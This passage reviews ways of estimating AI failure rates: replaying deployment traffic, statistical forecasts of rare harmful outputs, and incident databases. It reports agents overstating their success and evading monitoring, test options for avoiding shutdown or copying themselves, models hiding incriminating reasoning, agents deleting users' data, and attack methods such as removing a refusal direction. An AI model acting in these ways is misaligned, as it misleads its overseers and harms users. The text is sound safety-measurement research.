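The limit for discovering new behaviours is higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 answers. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. The audit found no new behaviours in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which suggests that none occurred above that rate, provided the audit does detect everything that appears at least ten times.

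A simulation of one million conversations would usually miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million, like those of the hypothetical assistant B in the first section. It has about a 90% chance of containing no case, and the audit might miss a case that did appear. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Sampling risky conversations more heavily could help, as could the other methods for very rare failures covered in the next section. Neither would help if the failure depends on a new ability that no old conversation calls for.

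### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. Their estimates had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

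Companies usually hide a model's private reasoning, which is another obstacle for outsiders. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a larger set of OpenAI models and found that hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing how sure the model was.

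The old chats are much less useful for predicting the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents as for the rest. That figure must have been calculated differently from the average of 3.6, which covers eight behaviours including these six, but it still suggests a serious weakness.

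An auditor can use the same public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Both rankings may partly reflect ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up, so their agreement doesn't show that either measures the most dangerous behaviour well. The judge could also favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

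Auditors still need operators' data to check their estimates. Sheahan and Carroll could calculate WildChat's errors only because they had OpenAI's private rates, and nobody has published the same check for another company's models.

### Coding agents and later system cards

Simulating an agent is harder because its answers depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the response to each action. This second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of online services.

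OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When OpenAI used the method to preview GPT-5.5 as a coding agent for its staff, GPT-5.5 behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

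OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses the method in the same way, with a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio compares two models on the work of OpenAI's staff, so it can't be used as a harm rate for the public. For forbidden content, the card still reports scores on hard prompts.

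Fewer flags could also mean that the graders caught a smaller share of the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its private reasoning, which the graders in the June study read when they looked for deception. In a made-up example, if a grader of this kind caught 80% of Sol's bad behaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it behaved just as badly. Astra also respected restrictions better in OpenAI's other tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

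In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* listed Deployment Simulation among the company's regular methods, alongside monitoring during training and internal use. Monitoring is still necessary because old conversations may not include the kind of work that a new model makes possible. In July, for example, OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

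Outsiders are beginning to get data on agents too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from the staff of Transluce, a research organisation. Agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. These rates are for agents already in use, but an auditor could replay the public sessions with a newer model, as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat, if the sessions include enough of the original code to simulate the tools.

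## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. To estimate how often such rare failures occur, researchers either extrapolate from near misses or make failures artificially common and then correct the estimate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, extrapolated in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They mainly used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast failures among tens of thousands of queries.

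### The chance that one query goes wrong

A model chooses its words partly at random, and some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries doesn't show this difference if it only records whether each answer was harmful and none were. Jones and colleagues measure the difference with the elicitation probability, p, the chance that one query produces a given bad behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 998 times out of 1,000 and complies twice, p is about 0.2%. For another request, p may be one in a billion, but a tester who sees one answer to each will almost certainly see two refusals.

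The researchers convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.

| Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|
| One in a trillion | −3.32 |
| One in a million | −2.63 |
| 1% | −1.53 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The score ranks queries in the same order as their probabilities but spaces them differently. Raising a probability from one in a trillion to one in a million adds only 0.7 to the score, while raising it from 50% to 99% adds 4.2.

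### Extending a line through the top ten scores

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 queries. Roughly one query in 1,000 would reach the highest score, and roughly one in 100 would reach the tenth highest. The difference between these two scores estimates how much the score rises when queries become ten times rarer. If each further factor of ten adds the same amount, the tester can forecast the score that one query in a million would reach without having seen such a query.

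Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect this. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the share of draws above a level τ is

S(τ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(τ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When τ is high, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−x) ≈ x for small x. Taking logarithms gives

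log S(τ) ≈ −τ/β + μ/β

which is a straight line in τ. Only the highest scores need to behave like this. The theory doesn't prove that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel type, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

The forecast takes three steps:

1. Fit the line log S(τ) = aτ + b to the ten highest scores, where S(τ) is the share of queries scoring above τ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
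2. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b.
3. Solve for the score, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

(Jones and colleagues print the sign of b the other way round in the last formula, apparently by mistake.)

In a hypothetical test, a = −3 and b = −12. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and Q(n) is −1.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.4%. For n = 1 million, Q(n) is 0.61 and the probability is about 58%.

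| Queries | Elicitation probability of the one-in-n query | Expected harmful answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.4 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 31% | 3.7 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 37 | Almost 100% |

The last two columns assume that each query gets one answer and that all queries follow the line. The average p over all queries is then 6e^(−12), or about one in 27,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would have a 96% chance of finding no failures.

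### Worst query, average rate or at least one failure

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, which suit different decisions.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and Q(n) is the forecast of that risk. The risk matters most when people can reuse a query, because someone who finds one that works 58% of the time can repeat it or post it online for others.

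The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the invented example, about one query in 490,000 produces a harmful answer more than half the time.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer across n queries, each answered once. This is the relevant figure if a single failure would be catastrophic.

None of these is the average rate that operators usually publish. The behaviour frequency can be an especially misleading substitute for it. In the example, queries that fail more than half the time produce only about 3% of the harmful answers, so an operator who found and blocked all of them would barely reduce the total. The rest come from queries that usually get a safe answer.

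A tester who knows the average rate can calculate the chance of at least one failure in n independent answers, but not the risk of the worst query. An average of one in 27,000 could mean that every query carries that risk, or that one query in 27,000 always fails.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers drew small test sets from these queries, made forecasts and compared them with the results for much larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

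A second set of experiments used 100,000 standing instructions, such as ones telling Claude to act as a medical or sales assistant. Claude then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

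| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a threshold (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Dangerous information: at least one failure (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst instruction | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

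An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but many of the true probabilities were minute, some around 10^(−40), and the average gap between forecast and result was under two percentage points. The probabilities were so small because the researchers, instead of generating answers, calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This shortcut takes little compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. At a probability of 10^(−30), it makes little practical difference whether a forecast is right or wrong by a factor of 50.

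A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku is more informative because the researchers sampled real answers, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and searched them for a telling keyword. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether that query would exceed 50%. For misaligned choices, the error in the table rises from 0.06 to 0.19 if we count only questions on which no test instruction had exceeded 50%, which are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

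Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times the number of queries in the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries because that is only somewhat further on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice the tested distance on that scale. They also drew the test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries in response to the model, and a new model may attract new uses.

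### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the errors come from. They identify three main sources.

The rank term is noise from not knowing how rare each top score is. The usual fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,001 level and the tenth highest as the one-in-100 level. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, their true rarities are about one in 1,780 and one in 105. The fit therefore attributes the rise in scores to a tenfold increase in rarity when the increase is about 17-fold. This makes the forecast too high on average, and the bias grows with the distance of the extrapolation. In the invented example, the correct forecast for 100,000 queries is 31%. The average bias that Schwarzer and Niekum calculate for ten scores and a hundredfold extrapolation would raise it to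 about 56%. Estimating each score's rarity differently can remove the average bias but not the random variation.

The curvature term arises when the highest scores don't follow a straight line. The line overshoots if scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, and falls short if they rise faster and faster. Unlike the rank term, this error depends on the model.

The third source of error is a rare group of dangerous queries that is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 20,000 contains an unusual kind of attack that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real queries will contain about five. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small model instructed to keep a password secret. In one illustration, they forecast that the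 worst prompt would have a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the true figure was 93%.

This third error is the most dangerous for an operator because it is falsely reassuring. A better formula can't fix it if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones. An operator can reduce the problem by collecting queries from known groups, such as a particular language or style of attack, and forecasting each group separately, but this doesn't help with groups nobody has thought of.

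Forecasts for real conversations have been too high in some cases and too low in others, although the rank term might suggest that they would usually be too high. An early version of the paper measured five properties of WildChat conversations, including the length and toxicity of answers, and found that the forecast was too high on average for four of them. The later version used only prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though the set being forecast was only eight times as large as the test set.

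Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a large remainder, then train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the result on the remainder. To stop the model from becoming predictably dangerous, they block any training signal that would raise a query's risk. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold, so the error itself fell roughly eightfold. In an early trial on a model 13 times as large, the squared error fell only about 1.4-fold. A developer using this method would also need to check the forecast on new kinds of queries, because the training could improve it only for the kinds used in training.

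### Importance sampling

Extrapolation also depends on good measurements of p, which require many samples. In the invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a p of about 0.4%. If a tester samples 100 answers to it, there is a 65% chance that none is harmful, in which case the estimate of p is zero and the score is minus infinity.

Importance sampling reduces this cost by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often, then giving each answer a weight to undo the change. If P(x) is the chance that the real model writes answer x, and U(x) is the chance that the unsafe version does, the estimate from k answers is

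p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P(x)/U(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Out of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, about 500 are harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's rate. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million answers to be as precise.

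The gain disappears if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the real model. Suppose the real model also gives a second harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million. The true rate of harmful answers is then 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the second answer, and the estimate will be half the true rate. About one sample in 1,000 will include the second answer, with a weight of 100, which pushes the estimate to about 10%, or 500 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low. The tester therefore has to know roughly which harmful answers the real model gives before measuring how often it gives them.

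*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes building the unsafe version by finding a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing, then partly removing it. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, the researchers can blend the two models' word probabilities or let the unsafe version write only the start of an answer. They choose the settings automatically using a tenth of the queries.

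The researchers tested importance sampling on five small open models and 313 harmful requests, comparing its estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers for similar accuracy. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary answers have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 failure, and the researchers left out requests with no observed failures.

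Repeated sampling also made the models look less safe. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed on 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had failed at least once on 74% of them and Qwen on 64%.

Small changes in wording also affected the chance of a harmful answer. Grok-3 reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading prejudice, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer other people who want the same thing.

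To cover new queries, the researchers estimated p for 30% of the reworded requests and used the results to predict the highest p among the rest. If F is the share of test queries with p at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. For example, if one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will is 63%. The predictions were close, but rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which made the task easier. The formula also gives a chance of zero if no test query exceeds the threshold, however large n is. Jones and colleagues' line can extrapolate beyond the highest p in the test, and more accurate values of p from importance sampling could improve it.

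### Newer ways to reach rare failures

Importance sampling uses only the unsafe version and the real model, but a tester can also use blends of the two. In Logit Path Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the real model. Suppose a blend with 40% of the real model complies 40% of the time, one with 60% complies 4% of the time, and one with 80% complies 0.4% of the time. The rate falls tenfold at each step, so the forecast for the real model is 0.04%. In their experiments on one small model, Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line, as in this example, once the rate was below 50%.

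In a test of separating prompts with at least one failure in 100,000 answers from prompts with none, the method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling. A method can rank prompts correctly while getting all their rates wrong, so this result doesn't show that the method can estimate rates to a given accuracy with 30 times fewer answers.

Other methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but pause partway through the answers. They then put more of the remaining effort into the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. They weight the results to correct for this uneven sampling, so if the tester makes ten copies of an unfinished answer, each copy counts for a tenth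 as much.

A related approach breaks one tiny probability into several larger ones. A one-in-a-million failure is equivalent to six successive one-in-ten steps, since 0.1^6 = 0.000001. The tester generates 1,000 queries, keeps the 100 that come closest to failure, creates variations at least as close, and repeats the process. Six rounds take about 6,000 queries, whereas ordinary sampling takes a million, on average, to produce one failure. The method works only if varying the near misses can lead step by step to the failure. If a model fails only when a query contains a secret phrase, for example, queries with half the phrase may appear no closer to failure than any others.

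*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies this approach to the chance that a particular word fragment becomes the model's top choice. It also proposes scoring estimates by the consequences of their errors, because an estimate that is too low can lead auditors to miss a real failure, while one that is too high leads them to investigate a minor problem.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a similar series of steps in a method called RareTrap. It needs only a model's answers, so it suits outside testers, who usually can't see the internal workings of commercial models. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers, and ten open models for both long and repetitive ones, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. RareTrap builds its prompts by turning random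 numbers into word fragments, so they don't resemble what real users write. The researchers warn that RareTrap's probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a failure happens in use.

The methods therefore answer different questions, and their results aren't interchangeable.

| Method | Question it answers | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
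| Jones and colleagues' line | How bad is the worst of n queries, how many queries usually fail, and will at least one answer be harmful? | Accurate elicitation probabilities for a representative set of queries |
| Importance sampling | How often does one query fail? | The model's weights (its internal parameters) and a suitable unsafe version |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | How often does one query fail? | Word probabilities from the model and an unsafe version |
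| Weighted Ensemble | How likely is a rare failure in the model's own answers? | A way to judge unfinished answers |
| RareTrap | What share of artificial prompts produces an answer beyond a set severity? | The model's answers and a graded measure of severity |

A tester can estimate the overall failure rate by averaging the rates for single queries over a representative sample of real queries. None of the sampling methods provides such a sample, and the harmful requests in public tests are far more dangerous than ordinary queries.

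Using 8 million generated texts, Dorman and colleagues studied the rarest outputs to date, which they estimate occur once in 100 trillion samples. Their experiments concerned the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories, not safety failures. Ordinary sampling can't check this estimate, since 8 million ordinary samples would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of containing even one such output. Testers can check a method on failures that occur once in 10,000 or 100,000 answers, but they must assume that it stays accurate for much rarer ones.

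## Public incident databases: what a count without a denominator shows

Public incident databases list harms that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. Unlike operators' logs, they are open to anyone, so journalists, researchers and officials often cite them as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful. The entries range from robotaxis to fake videos of politicians, and only some involve assistants. None of the databases has a denominator, because nobody knows how many conversations, car journeys or videos there were in total, including the harmless ones.

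### How an event becomes an entry

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered entry. Near harms also qualify, and the website encourages people to submit any event they are unsure about. The website credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total.

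The OECD's monitor is almost fully automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. They also classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model then checks whether the event matches an earlier entry.

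MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify each incident in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity, based on the database's reports. The tracker adds no incidents of its own, so a rise that appears in both sources is only one piece of evidence.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Automated news feed | AI Incident Database |
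| Who or what selects entries | Human editors | Language models | Nobody, since it reuses existing entries |
| Includes events without harm | Near harms | Hazards | Near harms |
| Recent total | About 1,600 (numbering reached 1618 in July 2026) | About 17,629 (September 2026) | About 1,600 |

The last two totals come from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and MIT's *How is AI harming us?*.

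### Why the OECD's total is 11 times as large

Part of the gap comes from hazards, which are entries that describe no actual harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in the first half of 2026, so hazards made up more than a third of the entries. Some hazard entries only report public remarks. In September 2026, for example, the monitor added one for a UN official's call to regulate AI and another for a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive warned about AI agents.

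Duplicates also inflate the total. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement could become three entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries when they searched for US cases in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

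The monitor also finds incidents that the human editors miss, partly because it covers news in many languages. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They used language models to screen out hazards and join reports of the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's automated news monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases.

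No public database is close to complete. Charlotin's list of court cases involving material that AI invented has 2,334 entries, more than the AI Incident Database has for all kinds of harm combined.

### Yearly totals keep changing

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives the most widely quoted yearly figures. It reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022.

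The count for a given year grows over time because editors keep adding old incidents. Stanford HAI warns about this in a footnote, as does Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series. The entries added between May and July 2026 include at least 37 dated 2025 and four dated 2024. Adding them to Stanford's figures gives at least 399 for 2025 and 237 for 2024, and the increase from 2024 to 2025 becomes 68%.

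Other high figures measure different things. The entry number 1618 is a running total for all years, and the 435 incidents that Stanford HAI reports for January 2026 come from the OECD's monitor.

### 148 new entries and a search in Kosovo

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026. Atherton places 11 of them in a group about chatbots and interpersonal harm, including self-harm and violence. In the previous three months, a similar group had nine entries out of 109. The count therefore rose while the share fell from 8.3% to 7.4%, but we can't infer much about chatbots from either change. At least eight of the 11 cases date from 2024 or 2025, so they aren't evidence of what happened in the summer of 2026.

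The political entries show how much one person's search can change a category's share of the incidents. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local news coverage and work backwards to earlier incidents. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population, and 14 of those are among the 25 entries on political influence. Without those 14, the political share of the batch would have been 8% instead of 17%.

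Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of how often harms occur. The search was still worthwhile, because it preserved reports that had received little attention outside Kosovo. He had run similar searches of Balkan news earlier in the year. If he searches Peruvian news next, the number of recorded incidents there will probably rise in the same way.

### What else can raise or lower a count

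A more widely used chatbot will produce more incidents even if each use is as safe as with other chatbots. At least eight of the 11 chatbot entries (73%) concern ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main AI services in 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT's share of the entries is therefore about what would be expected from its popularity, although 11 cases are too few for a proper comparison.

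Incident counts also depend on press attention. Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. News coverage may even move in the opposite direction from harm. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) found that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer.

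Lawsuits give journalists names, dates and documents, sometimes long after the harm. This makes harms with an identifiable victim and a company to sue more likely to be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce a single event to report. A person who gradually stops making decisions without Claude will probably never appear in an incident database.

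The OECD shows incidents as a percentage of all AI-related news. This corrects for changes in media attention only if coverage of every AI topic grows at the same rate. If newspapers double their coverage of AI companies' share prices, the percentage falls even when AI systems harm as many people as before.

### More reports, but perhaps fewer failures per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate changes in use from changes in safety. They estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

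| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

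If these estimates are right, more people received bad responses, but each conversation became less likely to produce one. A reader could not infer either change from the database entries alone.

The estimates are weak, though. Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult conversations to all conversations about suicide or self-harm, including those with other companies' chatbots, so their estimate of bad responses is probably far too high. They also assume that 0.15% of users had such conversations each week in both years. The direction is more believable than the totals, because use grew quickly and OpenAI's newer models did better in its tests. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues calculate only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32%, the trend is unclear.

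The entries are also hard to add up. The 12 matches for 2025 include six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader stories. The software that Mengesha and colleagues used to count harms gave a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 for these 12 entries, almost all of it from two of the broader stories.

### Trends by type and severity

MIT's classifications make the AI Incident Database easier to search, but many of the published trends are shares of reported incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, but the number of these failures may not have fallen. If 50 of 100 incidents were system failures in one year and 60 of 300 in a later year, the share would drop from 50% to 20% even though there were ten more failures. The large increase in fake videos and images since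 2022 could have lowered the share in this way.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise tracks the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes. A theme's share may fall only because journalists have become more interested in something else.

Severity ratings are less reliable still. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences and agreed on joint ratings. Several language models matched the joint ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, which is a low standard. The researchers also used the same ten incidents to improve their instructions for classifying legal risk, so the final scores for that category may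 be too favourable. They plan a larger study that will check the results on separate incidents.

### How drug regulators use incomplete reports

Drug regulators face a similar problem. Doctors and patients report only a small fraction of suspected side effects, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Analysts therefore often check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, a pattern called disproportionate reporting.

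Suppose a regulator has these reports (the numbers are invented):

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 5% of reports about the new drug and 1% of reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 ÷ 400) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 5

A common rule of thumb is to investigate if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2 and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

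Some kinds of under-reporting cancel out in the ratio. If doctors report one in 20 reactions of every kind, the ratio is the same as if they reported them all. It also stays at 5 if extra attention to the new drug doubles every type of report about it. But if a newspaper story about liver failure made doctors three times as likely to report that reaction to the new drug, there would be 60 liver reports out of 440, and the ratio would rise to 13.6 with no change in the drug's safety.

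A ratio of 5 also doesn't mean the new drug causes liver failure five times as often. The true frequency could be one patient in 100 or one in a million. If a drug caused five times as many reactions of every kind as its competitors, its ratio for each reaction would be about 1, and this method would miss the danger.

Researchers could calculate similar ratios for AI, for example by comparing the share of one chatbot's incidents that involve self-harm with the share for other chatbots. This would be a reasonable way to choose cases for closer study, but it can't correct for publicity about a particular harm from a particular product, which is common in AI reporting. Drug regulators can follow up a suspicious ratio with prescription records and studies of patients, but for AI assistants, operators hold most of the equivalent data.

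### Estimating missing incidents from overlap

If two databases find incidents independently, their overlap can indicate how many both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose database A lists 200 incidents, database B lists 150, and 60 appear in both. A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If that is typical, A contains 40% of all incidents, so there are 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 in total. In general,

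total ≈ (incidents in A × incidents in B) ÷ incidents in both

Together the databases list 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 incidents, which leaves an estimated 210 that neither has found.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out the main assumptions of capture-recapture: the samples must be independent, and every member of the population must be equally likely to appear in a sample. AI incident databases violate both because they mostly rely on the press. If 1,000 incidents happen and newspapers cover 300, database A might record 200 of those 300 and database B 150, each at random. About 100 will appear in both, so the estimate is 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, which is the number of incidents in the newspapers. Together the databases contain 250 incidents, so the estimate implies that they have missed 50, when they have actually missed 750.

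Missed matches cause the opposite error. If researchers recognise only 30 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate doubles from 500 to 1,000. Allmendinger and colleagues set their software to keep reports separate when in doubt, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. That is sensible for building a list, but it could make an estimate based on overlap too high.

More complex models can allow for some of these problems. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) allows for lists that depend on each other and for people who are harder to find. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate deaths that none of them recorded. But if every list depends on newspapers, a model can't use those lists to estimate how many incidents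 newspapers ignore. A list from hospitals, courts or operators would be more useful than another collection of news stories. MIT's tracker can't serve as a second list because it overlaps completely with the AI Incident Database.

### Uses that don't need a rate

A single well-documented incident can reveal a new kind of harm. Between February and April 2026, the AI Incident Database added reports that AI agents had deleted a company's production database, a user's entire drive and 15 years of family photos. An engineer can see from these reports that an agent should ask for confirmation before deleting files, even without knowing how often such deletions happen.

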